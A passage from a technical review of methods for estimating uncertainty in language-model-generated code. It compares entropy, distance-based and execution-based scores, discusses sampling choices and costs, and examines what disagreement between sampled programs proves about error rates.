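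He and colleagues illustrate the benefit of distance with two LiveCodeBench tasks on which ten samples split eight to two. On the first task, replacing every digit with the largest one, the two groups differ on one input in ten, and the served answer passed the tests. On the second, simulating pouring water between a glass and a mug, the groups differ on every input and both are wrong. The ordinary entropy is 0.50 for both tasks, while SDE rises from 0.016 on the first to 0.16 on the second, and DSDE from 0.02 to 0.80. Distance accounts for a factor of ten in DSDE's fortyfold increase. The remaining factor of four arises because the served answer was in the larger group on the first task and in the smaller one on the second, which would also have shown up in the share of samples that disagree with the served answer.

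### Entropy of the agreement matrix

A third option keeps the agreement between every pair of programs. For the ages example this is a table with ten rows and ten columns. Each entry is the share of probe inputs on which two programs agree: 1 within a group, 0.8 between A and B, and 0.2 between C and either of them. Dividing the table by 10 makes its diagonal add up to 1. Call the result $\rho$ and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{10}$. The von Neumann entropy is

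$$H_{\mathrm{vN}} = -\mathrm{Tr}(\rho \ln \rho) = -\sum_k \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

The eigenvalues of such a table are never negative and add up to 1, so they can be used like probabilities in the formula. If the three groups disagreed on every input, the eigenvalues would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the result would equal the ordinary entropy of 0.898. Because A and B mostly agree, they share one large eigenvalue, and the actual values are 0.826, 0.095 and 0.079, with seven zeros. The entropy is 0.58, or 0.25 of the maximum.

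Physicists use this measure for quantum systems in a mixture of states. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, applied it to text answers because semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as it separates "apple" from "house". They build the table from an entailment model's probabilities, after transforming them so that the table has no negative eigenvalues. They also prove that ordinary semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. With programs, the shares of matching outputs can go into the table directly.

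Ren and colleagues adopted the measure for code because the average agreement between programs hides how the agreement is organised. Two invented sets of ten programs, each run on five inputs, show the problem:

| Score | Nine programs agree fully and one differs on every input | All ten agree on four inputs and give ten different outputs on the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
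| SDE | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Entropy over groups | 0.33 | 2.30 |

If each input has one right output, as many as nine programs in the first set can be correct, but at most one in the second. SDE is the same for both sets, so it doesn't reflect this large difference in the possible pass rate. Von Neumann entropy differs between the sets, but so does ordinary entropy. Ren and colleagues did not compare their score with a simpler summary of the same program runs, so their results don't show that the matrix is worth the extra complexity.

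Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, start from a different weakness of entropy. When every answer forms its own group, entropy based on counts is always $\ln n$ for $n$ answers, however similar or different they are. They found that longer text answers tend to form more groups. Their score needs no groups at all. With $f(a_i,a_j)$ the similarity of two answers and $\tau$ a scaling constant, it is

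$$\mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The exponential gives the most similar answers the most influence, so one odd answer has less effect on the rest. If $f$ is the share of matching outputs and $\tau = 1$, the ages example scores −3.11. The scale runs from −3.30, when all programs agree fully, to −2.46, when no two programs agree on any output. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD reading questions, the score's AUROC was 0.07 higher than semantic entropy's. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the score on programs, and they note that code would need a suitable similarity function.

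The table collects the values for the ages example.

| Score | Value | Uses distance | Depends on the served answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3 | No | No |
| Entropy over groups | 0.898 (0.39 of the maximum) | No | No |
| Share of other samples that disagree | A 0.44, B 0.78, C 1 | No | Yes |
| SDE | 0.108 | Yes | No |
| Expected incoherence | 0.216 | Yes | No |
| DSDE | A 0.14, B 0.20, C 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
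| Von Neumann entropy | 0.58 (0.25 of the maximum) | Yes | No |
| SNNE | −3.11 | Yes | No |

### Why weighting by token probability is risky

All the scores in the table count each program once, whereas the original semantic entropy weights each answer by its probability. This weighting is risky for long programs because small differences per token multiply. If two 200-token programs have geometric mean token probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, the first is almost eight times as probable as the second.

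An example from Sharma and David shows what can go wrong. CodeGen's three wrong programs for the original version of the ages task each form their own group, and their rescaled probabilities are 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The paper gives an uncertainty of 7.4, which looks suitably high. But the formula it prints is

$$H = -\sum_{c} \log \tilde p(c \mid x)$$

where $\tilde p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of group $c$. This lacks the factor $\tilde p(c \mid x)$ in front of the logarithm. The value of 7.4 also requires logarithms to base 10, and natural logarithms would give 17.0. The standard formula gives about 0.005 nats (units of the natural logarithm), when the maximum for three groups is 1.10. By that measure the model is almost certain, although it wrote three programs that do three different things and are all wrong. Counting each program once gives the maximum of 1.10.

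Leaving out the factor raises the score in this case but causes a different error, because rare groups then contribute the most. With ten equally weighted programs, the printed formula gives 2.41 for a nine-to-one split and 1.39 for an even split, using natural logarithms. The even split gets the lower score even though it shows more uncertainty. Standard entropy gives 0.33 and 0.69, correctly ranking the even split higher.

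Dividing this sum by the number of groups gives the unweighted estimator of Kuhn and colleagues. They describe it as an unbiased estimate of the entropy, but that would be true if the average were over the sampled answers, with a six-member group counted six times, rather than over the distinct groups. For the ages example, the average of $-\ln p$ is 0.898 over the ten programs and 1.34 over the three groups. Dividing by the number of groups also leaves the two splits in the wrong order, with the nine-to-one split still scoring higher, at 1.20 against 0.69.

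The weighted estimator of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this error. It needs rescaled probabilities because length-normalised ones can add up to more than 1. Length-normalised weights rarely change the entropy much when the probabilities are similar. If the six programs in A each had a length-normalised probability of 0.96 and the other four each had 0.90, the entropy would be 0.88, compared with 0.90 from counting. Raw probabilities, by contrast, can let one program dominate the estimate.

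Bouchard and colleagues found no gain from weighting. Sharma and David's results were mixed, though it is unclear whether those results come from the formula as printed.

### Mutual information

The mutual-information method, which Sharma and David adapted from work on factual questions, is meant to measure missing knowledge, not variety among good answers. If a model has learned several good answers, adding its first answer to the prompt for a second round should not change how likely it is to give the others. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer, the first answer may influence the next one.

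Let $\mu_1(i)$ be the probability that the first program falls in group $i$, and $\mu_2(t \mid i)$ the probability that the second falls in group $t$ when the first was in group $i$. The score compares the joint probability of the two answers with what it would be if the second did not depend on the first:

$$I = \sum_{i,t} \mu_1(i)\,\mu_2(t \mid i)\, \ln \frac{\mu_2(t \mid i)}{\sum_j \mu_1(j)\,\mu_2(t \mid j)}$$

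The ages example has only one round of answers, so the score depends on what would happen in a second round. If the second program falls in A, B or C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 regardless of which program is in the prompt, the mutual information is 0. If the second program always behaves like the one in the prompt, the mutual information is 0.898, the full entropy of the groups. Most real cases would be somewhere in between.

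Sharma and David suggest that mutual information did worse than entropy in their experiments because the problems are unambiguous. If each input has one right output, any disagreement is a sign of error, so there is no harmless variety to remove. Trying to remove it can hide errors. In the case with zero mutual information, four of the ten programs are wrong. The method might do better on requests that allow several answers, but Sharma and David left such tasks to future work.

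The calculation may also contain an error. In the paper's worked example, the nine joint probabilities add up to 1.09 instead of 1. The resulting mutual information is 2.18, although with three groups it can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10. If the experiments contain the same error, their results are weak evidence for or against the method itself.

### A taxonomy of the scores

He and colleagues classify ten methods by four choices: how to decide whether two answers are equivalent, whether to summarise the group sizes or compare pairs, which pairs to compare, and how to score a difference. The table shows how they classify six of the ten.

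| Method | Test of equivalence | Summary | Which pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entailment | Group sizes | – | – |
| Entropy by Sharma and David | Symbolic execution | Group sizes | – | – |
| HonestCoder | Text, syntax, data flow, embeddings | Pairs | All | Yes or no |
| Incoherence | Running on fuzzed inputs | Pairs | Served answer's group with the others | Yes or no |
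| SDE | Running on fuzzed inputs | Pairs | All | Graded |
| DSDE | Running on fuzzed inputs | Pairs | Served answer's group with the others | Graded |

The taxonomy is useful because two methods can use the same equivalence test with different formulas. But its entries for HonestCoder and Incoherence are doubtful. HonestCoder averages graded similarities, which can take any value between 0 and 1. Incoherence compares two independent samples, neither of which has to be the answer given to the user. It also averages over inputs, so a pair that differs on one input in ten contributes a tenth as much as a pair that differs on all of them. Earlier work therefore made more use of graded distance than the paper suggests.

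### SDE and DSDE on LiveCodeBench

In the main experiment, He and colleagues sampled ten programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, ran the programs on ten inputs, and treated the first program as the answer a user would receive.

| Model | pass@1 | SDE, AUROC | DSDE, AUROC | HonestCoder, AUROC | DSDE and share of tests passed, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.827 | 0.844 | 0.646 | −0.62 |
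| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 0.826 | 0.844 | 0.646 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.794 | 0.808 | 0.668 | −0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.818 | 0.825 | 0.739 | −0.61 |

DSDE's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.20 higher than HonestCoder's. However, the results for the two OpenAI models may not be independent. Their AUROCs for DSDE agree to four decimal places, and those for HonestCoder agree to three on the full set and at every level of difficulty. That is a strange coincidence for models with such different pass rates, so it is safer to count the two sets of results as one.

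DSDE's advantage over SDE was small, at most 0.018 on this benchmark and less than 0.01 on the others, probably because the first sample is usually in the largest group. In that case, it makes little difference whether the score refers to the served answer or to the whole set. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SDE did slightly better, at 0.778 against 0.769. He and colleagues suggest that this model's first sample was less representative of the rest, but the gap is too small to need much explanation.

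Distance added little to predictions of whether a program passes, since plain entropy did about as well as SDE for GPT-4o-mini. It helped more with partial correctness, where the Pearson correlation with the share of tests passed was −0.54 for entropy and −0.59 for SDE. This fits the ages example, in which distance indicates how wrong a program is better than it indicates whether the program is wrong. The experiment did not compare DSDE with the plain share of samples that disagree with the served answer, so it doesn't show how much DSDE gains from distance.

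Some of the AUROC comes from telling hard problems from easy ones. For GPT-4o-mini, DSDE reached 0.844 on all problems, but 0.796 on easy, 0.752 on medium and 0.829 on hard problems. For Gemini, it reached 0.808 overall and between 0.730 and 0.762 within each difficulty level. Someone who already knows how hard a task is would therefore learn less from the score than the overall figure suggests. For Claude, the AUROC on easy problems was 0.48, but Claude solved 95% of them, so this result depends on a small number of failures.

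The scores were somewhat weaker on other benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, DSDE's AUROC was 0.75 on MBPP and between 0.75 and 0.80 on HumanEval-X, which has the same 164 problems in Python, Java and C++. On BigCodeBench, where the researchers had to group programs differently, it was 0.67.

### Combining different signals

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three signals that can fail for different reasons:

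- **Token entropy** is the average of the five highest token entropies in the served answer.
- **Plan agreement** comes from ten solution plans that the model writes in plain language, with 6 to 10 steps each and no code. The plans' steps are compared by ROUGE-L, and the uncertainty is 1 minus the average similarity between two plans.
- **Self-written tests** are ten tests, including expected outputs, that the model writes for the task. The uncertainty is the share that the served answer fails.

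Each signal has its own scale, so the method replaces every value with its rank among all the tasks in the evaluation and rescales the ranks to run from 0 to 1. With the rescaled values marked by a tilde, the combined score is

$$U = 0.2\,\tilde U_{\text{tokens}} + 0.4\,\tilde U_{\text{plans}} + 0.4\,\tilde U_{\text{tests}}$$

A new task has no rank by itself, so anyone using the score in practice would need a stored set of earlier tasks for comparison.

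The test signal compares one program's outputs with those the model predicts, rather than with those of other sampled programs. The predictions can be wrong. In the ages example, if the model writes tests for the five probe inputs and predicts every output correctly, a program from A has an uncertainty of 0 and one from B has 0.2. If the model misreads the task as "60 or more" when it writes the tests, the values are reversed.

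The experiments tested five open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on four collections of Python problems: HumanEval, MBPP, and the introductory and interview problems from APPS, a set of programming exercises and contest problems. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.776, against 0.696 for the best baseline, which compares samples by CodeBLEU. For Qwen3-14B, the combination reached 0.800, and the best single signal, the self-written tests, reached 0.763. On the introductory APPS problems, however, token entropy alone did better for that model, with an AUROC of 0.813 against 0.792 for the combination.

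Removing one signal at a time shows which of them matter. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, the results were:

| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.748 |
| Without token entropy | 0.746 |
| Without plan agreement | 0.739 |
| Without self-written tests | 0.617 |

Nearly all the useful information in this case came from the tests. The paper argues that the three signals complement each other because their correlations are low, from 0.10 to 0.22, but random noise would also have a low correlation with the other signals. The drop in AUROC when a signal is removed is better evidence, and for two of the three signals it is less than 0.01.

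Token entropy is faster than the CodeBLEU baseline. On HumanEval with Qwen3-14B, it took 2.3 seconds per problem, including generating the answer, compared with 7.1 seconds for CodeBLEU. Both had an average AUROC of 0.728 across the four collections. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, however, token entropy averaged 0.59 and was below chance on HumanEval. Its performance also depends on which tokens are scored. For Qwen3-14B, entropy in the code alone had an AUROC of 0.716, while entropy in the comments alone had 0.375, meaning that uncertain comments went with correct programs more often than with wrong ones.

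Writing and comparing the plans took another 6.6 seconds per problem, and the tests took 3.1. Users who can run code can get most of the benefit in less time from the tests, either alone or with token entropy. None of the baselines runs the samples on shared inputs and compares their outputs, so it is unclear whether the combination does better than a score such as DSDE. The baseline closest to this approach was Sharma and David's symbolic grouping method, which averaged 0.70 for Qwen3-14B and 0.53 for Devstral Small, another open coding model. For both models, it did worse than comparing the samples by CodeBLEU.

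## Choosing the number of samples, the temperature and the number of inputs

All the execution-based scores depend on the number of programs the model writes, the temperature, and the number of inputs the programs run on. More programs reveal rarer behaviours, a higher temperature makes those behaviours more common, and more inputs help distinguish programs that behave differently on only a few inputs. Extra programs require more model calls, while extra inputs mostly require processor time. Changing the temperature changes what the score measures but adds almost no computation.

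### What a small sample misses

Suppose the group shares in the ages example are the model's true probabilities, 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The entropy is then 0.90, but a small sample will usually give less:

| Programs | Chance that all behave alike | Chance that C never appears | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 81% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 8% | 59% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 35% | 0.78 |
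| 25 | under 0.001% | 7% | 0.86 |

A small sample underestimates entropy more for a task with many rare behaviours than for one with two common ones, so it can rank the two tasks in the wrong order. The distance-based scores SDE and DSDE are less prone to this error. With $n$ programs, they average $(n-1)/n$ of their true value, which is 10% too low for ten programs and 33% too low for three. This factor is the same for every task, so it doesn't favour one task over another.

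McCabe and colleagues correct the entropy with a method from ecology. With $k$ observed groups and an estimate $\hat S$ of how many groups exist, the estimated coverage is $\hat C = k/\hat S$, and the corrected entropy is

$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C p_i \ln(\hat C p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C p_i)^n}$$

Multiplying each share $p_i$ by $\hat C$ reserves some probability for groups that the sample missed. The denominator is the probability that a group appears at least once in $n$ samples, so dividing by it gives more weight to groups that the sample could easily have missed.

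For $\hat S$, they take the larger of two counts. The first comes from the species formula, which gave 3.3 for the ages example. The second comes from a network that links the answers by their entailment probabilities. It is the sum of $\max(0, 1-\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected the network is. This count is 1 if all answers are equivalent and $n$ if none are related. They use it alone when every answer forms its own group, because the species formula then divides by zero. If shares of matching outputs replace the entailment probabilities, the second count for the ages example is 1.4, so the estimate stays at 3.3 and the corrected entropy is 1.06 instead of 0.90.

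McCabe and colleagues tested the correction on factual questions with five open models of up to 12 billion parameters. They measured how far estimates from ten samples fell from the semantic entropy computed with 100 samples. The correction had the lowest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The gain was largest on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, where the error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. The corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth of 11 methods at flagging wrong answers, while the uncorrected version ranked seventh or lower.

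The correction can overestimate entropy. On three questions, one model had a very rare second answer that turned up among the first ten samples, and the corrected entropy was about ten times the reference value. With programs, a model judge can also cause this error by wrongly separating equivalent programs, because the correction treats every group with a single member as evidence of unseen groups. For a nine-to-one split, the correction raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.53, which is a mistake if the tenth program is equivalent to the other nine. Until someone tests it on code, the correction is safer with groups formed by running the programs than with groups formed by a judge.

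### How many programs

Four studies of code varied the number of programs, but they measured different things:

| Study | Measure | Fewer than ten programs | Ten | More than ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valentin and colleagues, GPT-4o | Detection rate on MBPP / HumanEval | 2: 0.40 / 0.33; 5: 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 25: 0.77 / 0.83; 50: 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Bouchard and colleagues, five models | AUROC for the served answer | 5: within 0.01–0.02 of ten in most settings | 0.83–0.87 on Python | – |
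| He and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | AUROC of DSDE for the served answer | 3, on three inputs: 0.783 | 0.844, on ten inputs | 20: within 0.024 of ten, on 50 tasks |
| Ren and colleagues, average of 32 combinations of model and dataset | AUROC for whether any sample passes | 5: 0.635 | – | 25: 0.765; 50: 0.776; 100: 0.782 |

The detection rate is the share of tasks with a known error on which the sampled programs disagree. It keeps rising with more samples because one deviating program is enough for a detection, and a larger sample is more likely to contain one. Part of the rise is an artefact. A task counts as faulty only if at least one sampled program is wrong, so a larger sample also adds tasks on which the model rarely errs. Errors on these tasks are easy to detect because most of the other programs are right and disagree with the wrong one. The figures are also noisy. Valentin and colleagues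 report their default setting twice, with HumanEval rates of 0.70 and 0.73, so the slight drop from 25 to 50 programs is not meaningful.

AUROC for the served answer levels off sooner, because it depends only on whether wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. Bouchard and colleagues found steep gains on Python up to four samples and small ones after that. On SQL, the gains leveled off after five or six samples, and for some models the equivalence rate was still improving at ten.

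Ren and colleagues' curve starts low because a task counts as solved if any sample passes, even if success is rare. If 5% of a model's programs for a task pass, five samples will all fail 77% of the time, and the task will look like one the model can never solve. With 25 samples, this happens 28% of the time. Finding tasks that a model can't solve therefore takes more samples than checking one answer.

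Small samples also produce tied scores, because three programs can form groups in only three combinations of sizes, compared with 42 for ten programs. A graded distance breaks some of those ties, which may be why DSDE still works with three programs. He et al. report that using three programs and three inputs keeps about 93% of the full AUROC. However, chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the small setting keeps 82% of the full setting's improvement over chance.

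Their evidence that sampling more than ten programs brings no benefit is weaker, because it comes from 50 tasks. With 25 failures among 50 tasks, an AUROC of 0.84 has a standard error of nearly 0.06. Comparing settings on the same tasks is more precise, but it could still miss a gain of 0.02.

### How many inputs

More inputs cannot make up for too few programs. Valentin and colleagues prove that if $\lceil \ln\delta / \ln(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$ comparisons show no difference, the incoherence is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. Showing that incoherence is at most 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 comparisons, each with a new input and two new programs, so 118 programs in all. To save money, their experiments draw ten programs once and reuse them on 1,000 inputs. This gives a detailed comparison of those ten programs but no information about others the model could generate.

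Once there are enough inputs, the measured gains from adding more are small. With ten programs per task, going from 100 to 1,000 inputs raised the detection rate from 0.68 to 0.71 on MBPP and from 0.66 to 0.73 on HumanEval. Using 10,000 inputs raised it to 0.74 on MBPP and left it roughly unchanged on HumanEval. He et al. saw no trend between ten and 1,000 inputs on 50 tasks.

Very small input sets reduce accuracy. With 100 programs, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.68 on four inputs, 0.73 on eight and 0.78 on 20. For a similar number of runs, 25 programs on 20 inputs reached 0.765, while 100 programs on four inputs reached 0.681 and took more than twice as long.

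Ten inputs were enough in one study but not in the other, probably because the inputs came from different sources. He and colleagues mutated the benchmark's own test inputs, which were chosen to expose mistakes. Ren and colleagues used generic boundary values and inputs suggested by a model, which are closer to what an ordinary user has.

### Temperature and the served answer

The model from the first section gives `>` a probability of 0.7 and `>=` a probability of 0.3. At a temperature of 0.2, the probability of `>=` falls to 1.4%, and ten samples have only a 13% chance of including it. That chance rises to 89% at a temperature of 0.6 and 97% at 1.0.

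Raising the temperature improved results in two experiments, with most of the gain between 0.2 and 0.6. In Valentin and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o and ten programs, the detection rate on MBPP was 0.54 at a temperature of 0.2, 0.71 at 0.6 and 0.81 at 1.0. On HumanEval, the rates at the same temperatures were 0.56, 0.73 and 0.76. The cost rose by less than 3%. In He and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, the AUROC of DSDE was 0.779 at 0.2, 0.844 at 0.6 and 0.853 at 0.8.

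The rise in the detection rate overstates the benefit of a higher temperature, because a higher temperature makes a model occasionally fail tasks it would otherwise always solve. Those tasks then count as faulty and the disagreement between samples counts as a detection, but a user who gets an answer written at low temperature would never have seen the error. If the model above always serves its most probable program, it writes `>` every time and is always right, yet at a temperature of 1 about three in ten samples disagree with it. If the probabilities were reversed, the model would always serve the incorrect `>=`, and the same disagreement would be a valuable warning.

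Samples at high temperature therefore measure the model's uncertainty about the task, and the served answer may be more reliable than those samples. The judge-based scores of Bouchard and colleagues worked well on Python despite this mismatch. It is harder to say how much the mismatch weakens the scores, because none of the four studies of code varied the sampling temperature while keeping the served answer fixed. In the study by He and colleagues, the served answer is the first sample, so the graded answer changes with the temperature too.

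### Running costs

The table shows the time per task, in seconds, separately for model calls and for work on the user's own machine. The first four rows are He and colleagues' measurements with GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench. The last two are from Ren and colleagues, who give no unit but presumably mean seconds.

| Method | Programs and inputs | Model calls | Local work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
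| DSDE | 10 and 10 | 3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| HonestCoder | Not executed | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Semantic entropy with a model judge | Not executed | 13 | under 0.01 | 13 |
| Incoherence | 10 and 1,000 | 3 | 24 | 27 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 5 and 20 | 7.5 | 0.02 | 7.6 |
| Von Neumann entropy | 100 and 20 | 55.4 | 0.08 | 55.4 |

He and colleagues present DSDE as 79% faster than incoherence. Nearly all of that speedup comes from the choice to use ten inputs instead of 1,000, not from the formula. With 100 inputs, incoherence would need roughly a tenth of the execution time, and its detection rate would fall by three to seven percentage points.

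Execution times work out at 27 milliseconds per run for He and colleagues and 0.04 milliseconds for Ren and colleagues, so the two groups must have run or timed the programs very differently. Either way, a hundred short programs take far longer to generate than to run.

The dollar cost grows in proportion to the number of programs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, Valentin and colleagues paid 0.4 cents per task for two programs, 2.1 cents for ten and 10.3 cents for fifty. The cost varies even more with the model and the task. In Bouchard and colleagues' experiments, ten extra samples cost 0.05 cents on Java with Gemini Flash-Lite and 41 cents on SQL with GPT-4o, probably because the SQL prompts include descriptions of whole databases. With five samples, a judge adds five calls per task for the equivalence rate, or up to 15 for functional entropy. With ten samples, it adds ten calls for the equivalence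 rate, or up to 55 for functional entropy.

### Two starting configurations

For a small budget, a sensible start is the served answer plus five samples at a temperature of 0.8 to 1.0, all run on at least 20 inputs. Using only five samples lowers the AUROC for the served answer slightly, and 20 inputs cost little even if a model has to suggest some of them. If the programs run in milliseconds, a hundred mutated inputs are better. With this few samples, the share that disagree with the served answer (DSDE) works better than entropy. For GPT-4o on contest problems, the five samples would cost just under 2 cents. If the code cannot run, five judge calls can replace the inputs.

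With a generous budget, it is reasonable to sample 25 programs at a temperature of 1.0 and use several hundred inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, 25 programs cost about 5 cents per task. Going from 25 to 100 programs raised Ren and colleagues' AUROC by only 0.017 and more than doubled the running time. If tasks that the model nearly always solves show a lot of disagreement, the temperature is probably too high, and 0.6 is a good next value to try.

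If any disagreement between programs is enough to send an answer for review, one can draw the samples in batches of five and stop at the first disagreement. In the ages example, the first batch would reveal a disagreement 92% of the time, provided that an input contains a 60. All 25 samples would be needed only on tasks where the programs keep agreeing.

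## What disagreement proves, and what agreement does not

Differential testing relies on the principle that two programs can't both be right if they give different outputs for the same input. Valentin and colleagues used this principle to derive a lower bound on a model's error rate that needs no oracle. Agreement gives no matching upper bound, because samples can also agree when they all make the same mistake.

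### The bound

Let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be two programs sampled independently for the same task, $X$ a random input and $f^*$ the correct function. The incoherence, or chance that the two programs disagree, and the error rate are

$$I = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big), \qquad E = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)\big)$$

and the bound is

$$I \le 2E$$

If the two outputs differ, they cannot both equal $f^*(X)$, so at least one program is wrong on $X$. Each program is wrong with probability $E$, so the probability that at least one is wrong is at most $E + E = 2E$. The programs therefore differ with probability at most $2E$.

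In the ages example, programs from group B are wrong on one of the five inputs and the program from C is wrong on four. The error rate is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.14. Twice that is 0.28, which is indeed above the incoherence of 0.216. Someone without an oracle knows only the incoherence and can conclude that the error rate is at least half of it, 0.108.

The same argument works for whole programs. Two random picks from the ten programs behave differently on at least one input with probability 0.54, so at least 27% of the programs must be wrong. In fact, 40% are wrong.

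A slightly stronger bound follows from the independence of the two samples. Both programs are right on a random input with probability at least $(1-E)^2$, and then they agree. This gives

$$E \ge 1 - \sqrt{1-I}$$

In the ages example, the second bound raises the lower limit on the error rate only from 0.108 to 0.115. The improvement is larger when the samples rarely agree. An incoherence of 0.9 implies an error rate of at least 0.45 by the first bound and 0.68 by the second.

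To use either bound, one has to estimate the incoherence. Valentin and colleagues show that an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, with confidence $1-\delta$, takes at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

comparisons, each with two new programs and a new input. An accuracy of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 comparisons, or 1,476 programs. The test described earlier, which only looks for any disagreement at all, is much cheaper at 59 comparisons.

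The paper describes this test, which requires less computation, as a way to certify that a model generates correct programs for a task. That claim is too strong. The test puts an upper limit on incoherence, but the bound uses incoherence to give only a lower limit on error, so a model whose samples never disagree can have any error rate from 0 to 1.

### What the bound assumes

The proof requires exactly one correct output for every input. Where a task allows several, disagreement proves nothing.

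Estimating the error rate also requires a fixed distribution of inputs, and the result applies only to that distribution. If a fuzzer often produces negative ages, a disagreement about negative ages raises the incoherence, even though it may never matter to a user. Similarly, a limit calculated from random lists is weak evidence of how often a program will fail when it is used mostly on people who have just turned 60.

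The samples must also be independent. The experiments reuse the same ten programs for every input, so in them the bound holds only for a program picked at random from those ten.

Valentin and colleagues say that their method never produces false positives. This is true if a positive means that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, but not if it means that the program a user receives is wrong. In the ages example, the disagreement proves that the model sometimes fails, yet the user still receives a program from the correct group with probability 0.6.

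The difference is larger for reliable models. Suppose each sample is correct with probability 0.95 and every wrong sample causes a visible disagreement. Ten samples then disagree on 40% of tasks, but the served answer is wrong on only about one in eight of those. Rejecting every answer whose samples disagree would mostly reject correct programs, and drawing more samples would make this worse.

### How many errors disagreement reveals

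Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and the 426 hand-checked MBPP tasks. Each model wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.6, and the programs ran on 1,000 fuzzed inputs. A reference program supplied the correct outputs. The detection rate averaged 69% on MBPP and 66% on HumanEval.

About a third of the tasks with known errors therefore gave no warning. If agreement were good evidence of correctness, the error rate on tasks without disagreement would be close to zero. On average, it fell only from 30% to 19% on MBPP and from 11% to 5% on HumanEval. The averages also hide large differences between models:

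| Model | MBPP: detection rate | MBPP: mean error, all tasks → no disagreement | HumanEval: detection rate | HumanEval: mean error, all tasks → no disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 26.9% → 21.5% | 28% | 6.1% → 5.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 27.2% → 21.4% | 30% | 6.3% → 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 27.7% → 16.4% | 70% | 9.3% → 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 40.2% → 15.4% | 92% | 21.4% → 2.6% |
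| Average of 16 models | 69% | 30.1% → 18.7% | 66% | 10.5% → 4.7% |

Disagreement between samples is the best indicator of errors for the weakest model in the table, Llama 3.1 8B. This model makes many mistakes but rarely repeats the same one across samples, so when its ten programs agree on a HumanEval task, the error rate is about an eighth of the usual level. Claude 4 Opus makes fewer mistakes but repeats most of them in every sample, so its error rate is almost unchanged when its ten programs agree.

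This is worrying for the whole approach, because current models are much stronger than any of these. The pattern isn't fully consistent, since DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error rate on MBPP and a detection rate of 65%. Still, a model with a low error rate doesn't necessarily produce useful disagreement.

Some of the undetected error on MBPP probably doesn't come from real mistakes by the models. Each of the 16 models had a mean error of at least 23% there, which is high for short beginner tasks. The experiment counts every difference from the reference program as an error, even on fuzzed inputs for which the task description doesn't specify an output. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference programs wrong. The 19% therefore probably overstates how often models share a real mistake.

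### Ranking models without an oracle

In the same experiment, Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by pass@1 and by the share of tasks on which a model's samples disagreed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. They conclude that incoherence can reliably replace an oracle for comparing models. If so, new benchmarks would take much less work to make, because nobody would have to write reference programs.

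However, the agreement depends on the measure used. The rankings count only whether a task has any error or any disagreement. The extended version of the paper also lists each model's mean error and mean incoherence, which reflect how often errors and disagreements occur. Ranking the models by those two averages gives a correlation of 0.88 on HumanEval but only 0.57 on MBPP. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick has the third-lowest mean incoherence but only the eleventh-lowest mean error, while DeepSeek-V3 has the tenth-lowest mean incoherence and the second-lowest mean error.

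Ranking models by incoherence also rewards consistency, even when the answers are wrong. A model that answered every request with a program that returns 0 would rank first. Developers could improve their models' rank by training them to vary less, without making them more accurate. The method is therefore safer as a rough check on models that nobody has optimised for it than as a public leaderboard.

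### When every sample makes the same mistake

Ren and colleagues describe a case from HumanEval. Task 163 asks for the even digits between two integers, which can only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B kept writing programs that return even integers, such as 10 and 12. An example in the prompt, with a range from 2 to 8, fits both interpretations. The normalised von Neumann entropy over 100 samples was 0.0485 on a scale from 0 to 1, and none of the samples passed the tests.

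Ren and colleagues suggest that the model made this mistake because finding even integers in a range is a much more common exercise in its training data. They did not test this, but it would explain why drawing more samples didn't help. Running the programs on more inputs wouldn't help either, because programs that implement the same misreading return matching outputs on every input.

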